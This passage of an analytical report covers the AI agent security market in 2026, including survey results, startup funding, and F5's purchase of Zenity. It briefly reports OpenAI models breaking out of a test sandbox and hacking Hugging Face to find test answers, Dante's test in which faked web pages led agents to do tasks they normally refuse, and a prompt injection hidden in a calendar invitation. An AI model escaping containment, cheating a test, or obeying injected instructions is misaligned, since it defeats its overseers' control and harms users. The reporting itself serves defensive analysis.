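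*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came second, controls that companies built themselves third, and products made specifically for AI security last. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so specialist products may be even less common elsewhere.

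The result surprised Zeltser, given how many such products there are. An investor could take it to mean that Vero has a large market still to reach, or that existing tools do well enough. Zeltser thinks it makes sense to start with existing tools but advises checking what they cover. A team that finds its tools don't cover coding agents would have a much better reason to contact Vero than one that has only read about the risk.

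### Employees without guidance

Surveys suggest that many employees have never heard the rules that such software would enforce. Nearly half of Canadian office workers have received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026). The survey came from the International Society of Automation, a professional association that writes industrial standards and sells training, so it benefits when employers decide their staff need more training.

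Some of those workers may have received an email about AI and forgotten it, which is hardly better for security than receiving none. A company can therefore have an AI policy, as 66% did in IANS's data, while its staff are unaware of any rules.

Written guidance costs little, so a company should probably start there before paying for enforcement software. Developers who know that agents aren't allowed to read live keys can set up their agents accordingly. Enforcement software can also help teach the rules if it explains each refusal, since people tend to ignore training until a rule affects something they are trying to do. Guidance works less well on agents, which can break the rules even when their users know them.

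*CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,600 CISOs for Proofpoint, which sells security software. About 85% called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years. Eight in ten said their companies expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise.

The sample is much larger than IANS's, but the question is easy to agree with because few managers in any department would say their resources had kept up with their duties. The result fits Vero's pitch about overworked teams, but it fits the pitches of other companies selling to CISOs about equally well.

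### What a CISO cannot report

A CISO can describe the company's job titles fairly reliably, but not its security, because CISOs can't report agents they don't know about. If a company installs good discovery software and finds 50 unknown agents in a week, its CISO may rate the risk higher than before, even though the company is now safer. In a survey of perceived risk, that company could look worse than one that never checked.

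People can also be sincerely wrong about whether they have fixed a problem. If LiteLLM's staff had been surveyed in the summer of 2026, they would probably have said they had dealt with their leaked master key, but the key still worked.

Insurers face the same difficulty. Hinton points out that a proposal form records only what the applicant knows and declares. Some insurers already limit their losses in other ways. QBE, for example, has capped what it pays when criminals use a customer's stolen keys to run AI.

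Surveys would be more useful if they asked for facts that companies can look up, such as how many agents hold an administrator's credentials, how long the last leaked key kept working, and how many forbidden actions succeeded when staff deliberately attempted them. Most companies could not yet answer the last question, because 71% of those in IANS's data had not tested their AI systems at all.

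## Investment and acquisitions in AI agent security

Fifteen days after Vero announced its seed round, F5, an American company that sells network management and security software, agreed to buy Zenity for about $700 million. Zenity's product does much the same job as Vero's. Deals are a different kind of evidence from surveys of CISOs, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But investors are predicting what a company will be worth, which depends on whether its software works, how many customers will buy it, how many rivals appear, and whether a larger company will want to own it.

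### What a seed round buys

The money from a seed round goes into the company's bank account, and the investors own part of whatever the company is worth later.

Vero's valuation isn't public, but suppose its investors paid $11 million for 20% of the shares, a percentage invented for this example. At the same price per share, the whole company would be worth $55 million, including the $11 million it just received, although nobody in this example has offered $55 million for it.

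Seed money mostly pays salaries. If Vero spent $7 million a year and earned nothing, $11 million would last about 19 months, until June 2028. Raising more money usually takes several months, so the company would have little more than a year to produce results worth showing new investors. Revenue from customers would extend that time.

Later funding rounds create new shares, which reduces the seed investors' stake. Suppose it falls from 20% to 10%, and a larger company then buys Vero for $700 million. The seed investors would receive $70 million, or 6.4 times their $11 million. If every other outcome left them with nothing, they would break even on average with a 16% chance of that sale (11 divided by 70), so a sensible investor could back Vero while thinking it would probably fail.

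Zenity's history shows why investors accept such odds. Its seed round in 2021 valued the company at $15 million, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026). Vertex, a venture capital fund that helped lead the round, stands to make 20 to 30 times its initial investment, which is equivalent to almost doubling its money every year for five years. Few startups do this well, but one that does can cover a fund's losses on many others.

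### Vero's rivals and their money

The table lists some of the 2026 funding announcements by companies that secure AI agents. The details of Zenity's round come from *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* (Gordon, 2026), and those of Dante's come from *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026). A Series C is a later round, normally for a company that already has customers and needs money to expand.

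| Company | Date | Amount | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 3 August 2026 | $125 million | Series C | Finds agents, checks their actions and blocks those that break policy |
| AIR Security | 2026 | $50 million | Announced on leaving stealth | Examines skills, plug-ins and MCP servers for malicious instructions |
| Bloom Security | 2026 | $20 million | Seed | Protects the computers on which employees run agents |
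| Vero Security | 18 November 2026 | $11 million | Seed | Finds agents, turns policies into controls and blocks forbidden actions |
| Dante Security | 24 November 2026 | $10 million | Seed | Traces agents' actions and ties each agent to a responsible employee |

Some announced funding totals include money raised earlier, so adding up a year of headlines will count some of it twice. Pluto, another startup in the field, announced $42 million in 2026, including earlier funding. AIR Security's $50 million may also cover more than one round, because startups leaving stealth often announce everything they have raised so far. Zenity's $125 million was a single round, and the company has raised about $185 million in all.

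Zenity is the rival most like Vero. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Zenity's customers describe in ordinary language what agents must not do, and an AI assistant turns the descriptions into guardrails. The software updates the guardrails when a customer adds an application. It checks every action an agent takes, and if it finds a breach, it blocks the action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. Except for the option to shut down an agent, all of this also fits Chaturvedi's description of Vero. Both companies have founders from Unit 8200 and offices in Tel Aviv and New York.

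Zenity is much further along than Vero. It was founded in 2021 and had 230 employees in August, while Startupim's directory listed Vero with ten or fewer in June. A CISO who has read only the public descriptions would struggle to tell the two products apart, but Vero may have an advantage that isn't public yet. Vero claims to have produced more than 15 controls from one policy, which suggests that it changes settings in many of a customer's systems. If it does this better than Zenity, customers would have a good reason to choose it.

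Dante focuses on a different problem, which is that an agent usually acts with the valid credentials of a real employee, so a risky action looks like an approved one. Dante therefore gives every agent a named human owner and traces what the agent was told to do, what it did, and which data it touched. If the web shop's coding agent tried to delete a test database, Vero's approach would be to block the deletion, while Dante's would be to tell the security team which person owns the agent so they could call them.

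Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It says it could get them to do tasks they would normally refuse, because they treated faked web pages as genuine permission, and that its platform then identified what they had done and who was responsible. The test supports the claim that agents are easy to deceive, which AgentDojo had already shown with many more cases. It is weaker evidence that the product works, because Dante designed the attack and knew what its software had to find.

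Every check misses something, so a company that blocks agents' actions also needs a good record of the ones that got through. Blocking and recording therefore fit naturally into one product, and Zenity already combines them to some extent. When an agent breaks a policy, Zenity's platform logs the steps that led to the violation and identifies the user session that launched the agent. A small company with one good idea runs the risk that a larger rival will add it as a feature.

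### The price of Zenity

F5 announced the purchase on Thursday 3 December 2026, and most of the coverage appeared the next day. Reported prices range from $700 million to nearly $1 billion.

F5 itself puts the price of Zenity at about $700 million "on a cash-free, debt-free basis", plus F5 shares to retain Zenity's staff, according to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*, a summary of F5's press release. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an AI-written summary of F5's filings with the US securities regulator, gives the same price and basis. F5 will pay with its own cash and a loan of up to $500 million.

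"Cash-free, debt-free" means the price covers the business as if it had no cash and no debt. The buyer normally pays extra for any cash the company holds and deducts any debt from the price. If Zenity had $50 million in the bank and no debt, for example, F5 would pay $750 million and receive the $50 million along with the company.

Globes reported $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 stock. This may well be the same deal counted differently. The extra $50 million in cash could be money Zenity already holds, and the stock could be F5's payment to retain staff. F5 would leave both out of its headline price, but a newspaper's total of what Zenity's owners and employees will receive would include them.

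The explanation doesn't fit all the reported figures. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* also puts the deal at roughly $900 million, but adds the retention shares to get close to $1 billion. Globes writes that each of the two founders owns 10% and will receive about $100 million in cash, although a tenth of $750 million is $75 million. Some of these figures probably reflect heavy rounding or double counting. F5's own value for the retention shares would settle most of the discrepancies, but none of this coverage gives it.

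*F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a 30 November report in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist about talks on a deal worth about $1 billion in cash and stock. The price three days later was $300 million lower, but F5 may not have bargained it down, since the earlier figure may have included the retention shares and Zenity's cash.

The most reliable figure for the business itself is $700 million, because F5 faces legal penalties if it misleads its shareholders about the price.

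### How much the value rose

Globes reports that Zenity's August round valued it at $500 million. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, declined to give Gordon a valuation at the time, so the figure did not come from the company. Deutscher, citing CTech, reports a $200 million premium over the last valuation, which implies the same $500 million.

On those figures, the price rose 40% in four months. Globes compares $500 million with $900 million and writes that the valuation nearly doubled. That overstates the gain if part of the $900 million pays employees to stay, because the August valuation included no such payments.

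But 40% may be too low. Globes doesn't say whether the $500 million includes the $125 million that investors had just put in. If it does, they valued the business without that cash at about $375 million, and F5's cash-free $700 million is 87% more. If it doesn't, 40% is about right.

Either way, investors who bought shares in August had made a large gain by December. Zenity's sales can't have grown nearly that fast in four months, so most of the gain must reflect what F5 thought it could do with the company, or how much it wanted to keep a competitor from buying it first.

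F5 expects about $20 million of revenue from Zenity in F5's 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September. The acquisition should close between January and March, so the $20 million covers roughly six to nine months. This is equivalent to $27 million to $40 million a year, and F5 is paying about 18 to 26 times that amount. Buyers of mature software companies usually pay a much lower multiple of revenue, so F5's price makes sense only if Zenity's revenue grows several times over.

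Zenity has more than 50 large customers, according to a GovInfoSecurity report that KBY Technologies cites. If the revenue estimate is right, the average customer probably pays several hundred thousand dollars a year. Similar payments from Vero's "several" Fortune 500 companies would be a lot of money for a small startup, but there is no sign yet that they pay that much.

### Why F5 wanted it

F5 gives a technical reason for buying Zenity. F5's products sit in the path of traffic to the applications and AI models that agents use, so they can block a request. But they lack information about what the agent is supposed to be doing, and "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," as F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, says in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026). Zenity has more information about each agent, but it can block an action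 only where another company's platform allows it to.

The gap is real, and Vero has it too, because it doesn't own a network that already carries its customers' traffic. F5's description of Zenity as limited by its integrations is useful, given Zenity's money and five years of work, although F5 had an obvious reason to stress the limits of two products it was about to combine.

Anand gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. He says that with both products in place, the software blocks the instruction while the agent can still read the invitation and do its job. If this works reliably, it would be a big improvement on the detector in AgentDojo, which raises many false alarms. F5 plans to train Zenity's detection models on the traffic it sees. A startup with a handful of customers can't collect nearly as much data.

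F5 also had a financial reason to act. Its shares fell about 20% on 28 October after it forecast slower growth and lower profit margins, according to *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026). The company also announced plans to double its number of AI security salespeople and more than double its marketing of AI security products, so it needed products for the larger sales team to sell.

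The purchase makes F5 less profitable at first. F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2027 from $18.00–$18.30 a share to $17.25–$17.55, according to Faisal (2026) in *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million*. It expects its margins to start growing again in fiscal 2029. F5 also raised its 2027 revenue growth forecast by one percentage point, to between 9% and 10%, and expects Zenity to add at least one more point in each of the next two years.

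### Large suppliers are buying their way in

Zenity is F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025, according to the analyst firm Futurum, whose count appears in KBY Technologies' article. The earlier purchases include CalypsoAI, which protects AI models, and SurePath AI, whose network checkpoint inspects what employees send to AI services. F5 already sells an AI Security Platform that it says can discover, test and protect a company's AI systems. With Zenity, it will own most of the kinds of checks a large customer might want. KBY Technologies rightly points out that buying four companies doesn't combine their products into one, and advises customers to expect separate screens and licenses for a while.

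Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security software, bought Tessler's former employer, Astrix Security, in 2026. The sale helps Vero because investors tend to like founders who have helped build something a large company wanted. But Cisco's sales force now sells the product Tessler worked on, which competes with part of what Vero sells.

CrowdStrike, another large security company, has moved to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, which monitor and test AI systems. It has also agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion. The Zscaler deal is far bigger than the others, but it is weak evidence of demand for agent security because Zscaler has a large business protecting ordinary network traffic. Most of the year's total spending on security acquisitions is likewise not evidence of that demand.

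### What the AI makers already offer

Companies that make agents, or platforms for building them, can add their own controls. KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft now gives every new agent built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making business agents, its own identity in Entra, which many companies use to manage employee accounts. An agent with its own identity doesn't have to borrow a developer's login, one of the most common ways agents get too much access. KBY Technologies also mentions a new policy setting in Intune, Microsoft's software for managing work computers, for agents running on those computers.

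Companies can get some security controls directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, without a contract with a startup. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set permissions for Claude Code that individual developers can't override, and Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run. OpenAI gives large business customers access to records of their employees' ChatGPT conversations, which a security team can search for leaks.

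The controls that an AI agent's maker builds have a big advantage over those from an outside vendor. When Anthropic adds a feature to Claude Code, it can release the matching permission the same day, while Vero's customers have to wait for Vero to update its product.

The weakness is that each maker builds controls for its own agents. The web shop with three coding agents would have to write its rule about payment keys in three formats and check three sets of records. Anthropic has little reason to build good controls for OpenAI's products. Some customers will also be uneasy relying on the company that sold them an agent to tell them when the agent misbehaves. The case for Vero is therefore much stronger at a company with agents from many different makers than at one that uses Microsoft for nearly everything.

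Microsoft could also put outside security vendors at a disadvantage. Futurum's analyst says that Zenity integrates with Copilot Studio and supplies information for Microsoft's risk scores for agents. After the sale, Zenity will belong to a company that competes with Microsoft in security. KBY Technologies could not confirm the integrations from F5's press release and had not seen any comment from Microsoft. If they exist, Microsoft might keep them because customers like them, or neglect them and promote its own version. A startup that depends on access to other companies' platforms faces the same risk.

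### Where the customers' money comes from

A September 2026 study of security budgets by IANS and Artico found that AI leads new security spending, while budgets as a whole stay nearly flat. AI's lead is encouraging for Vero, but flat budgets mean that customers have to take most of the money for its product from other things they would have bought.

Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on security and that budget grows by 2% (both numbers are invented). It has $400,000 of new money for everything, including pay rises. A product that costs several hundred thousand dollars a year would use most of it. The CISO would have to cancel another product or persuade the executive in charge of AI to pay.

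A flat budget also favors a customer's existing suppliers. F5 can add agent security to a current contract and discount the whole package, which could win the sale even if its version is slightly worse. Vero has to win a new contract, which means passing a security review, negotiating with the customer's lawyers, and explaining why the existing suppliers aren't good enough. Its best argument would be that its software saves enough work to pay for itself, but it hasn't yet shown this.

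Companies can also start cheaply with the general-purpose tools Zeltser's respondents used most often. If AI is the leading source of new spending, some of that money probably goes to extensions of those tools.

### A lasting need or a crowded field

Optimists see the rounds and purchases as signs of a lasting need for agent security, because agents are spreading quickly, they act with employees' authority, and no single AI maker will police all of them. Assaf Harel, a partner at Norwest, which led Zenity's August round, argues in Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* that companies need a new approach to security and that Zenity's early start could make it the leader. If he is right about the need, there should be room for several large companies, and Vero is still early enough to become one of them.

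A skeptic would point out that many startups have nearly identical descriptions. When dozens of companies can build the same thing within a year or two, it probably isn't very hard to build, and large suppliers will add it to what they already sell. Customers would then have the protection without buying it from a separate company.

The second view seems more likely for most of these startups, and the Zenity deal supports it. Zenity had more money, staff and customers than nearly any of its rivals, and Kliger told Gordon in August that it had a rare chance to build "a massive company in a massive category". Four months later, he agreed to make it part of a larger supplier's platform. He may have received an offer too good to refuse. But if the best-placed independent company preferred to sell, the smaller ones will probably find it harder to stay independent.

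The need for agent security can outlast the separate market for it, as happened with spam filters, which companies once bought separately and now mostly get with their email service.

It wouldn't make Vero a bad investment either. TLV Partners has already sold several security startups to larger companies, and a sale to a supplier that wants to match F5 and Cisco could pay Vero's investors very well. Each acquisition removes a possible buyer, since F5 is unlikely to need another company like Zenity, but it also puts pressure on suppliers that still have no agent security product.

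Customers have more to worry about, because a new owner can raise the price, drop a connection to a competitor's product, or move the engineers to other work. GovInfoSecurity reports that F5 will keep selling Zenity as a separate product, but KBY Technologies could not find that promise in the press release and advises customers to get it in writing. A company that signs with Vero should ask for a contractual right to leave if Vero is acquired.

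### Why investment is weak evidence about the product

Seed investors can be right about the founders and the market size even if the software lets too many forbidden actions through. As the invented example showed, they can also expect to make money on a company that will probably fail.

Investors in a later round know more, because they can speak to customers and read the accounts. Even then, their judgments are less separate than a long list of names suggests. Yoni Geifman led Intel Capital's investment in Zenity, moved to the growth fund Qumra, and then invested again for Qumra in August. Two funds on the list therefore partly reflect one man's opinion. (It proved to be a profitable one.)

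The August announcement lists SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 as an investor in Zenity and includes praise from Tadashi Iida, chief information security officer of SoftBank's telecoms business, who said the product lets his company deploy agents confidently. His praise may be sincere, but his company is not an independent reference because a sister company owns shares in Zenity. Vero's future testimonials deserve the same check for ties to investors.

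Publicity also affects what investors pay. About two weeks before Zenity's round, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Kliger called it "an industry-defining moment". Zenity's investors had probably agreed on terms before the news, since large rounds take weeks to negotiate, but the publicity must have helped later deals. The incident took place inside an AI developer's testing program, so a product that monitors agents at an ordinary company could not have stopped it.

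F5's press release cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026 in support of the purchase. In the survey, 47% of organizations reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That figure is easy to believe and not very alarming if "incident" includes an agent opening the wrong file, but it would be astonishing if the word means a serious loss. KBY Technologies notes that F5 doesn't show the method behind the figure.

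F5's $700 million purchase of Zenity is better evidence of a useful product than a seed round is, because a buyer spending that much can examine the software, study how often it raises alarms, and see whether customers renew their contracts. F5 also had a strong reason to look carefully because its shareholders were already unhappy. So Zenity's product is probably useful to a fair number of large companies. But F5 didn't test Vero's software, and it has not published what it found about Zenity's. The coverage by Otto, Deutscher and Globes gives no rate of false alarms or misses.
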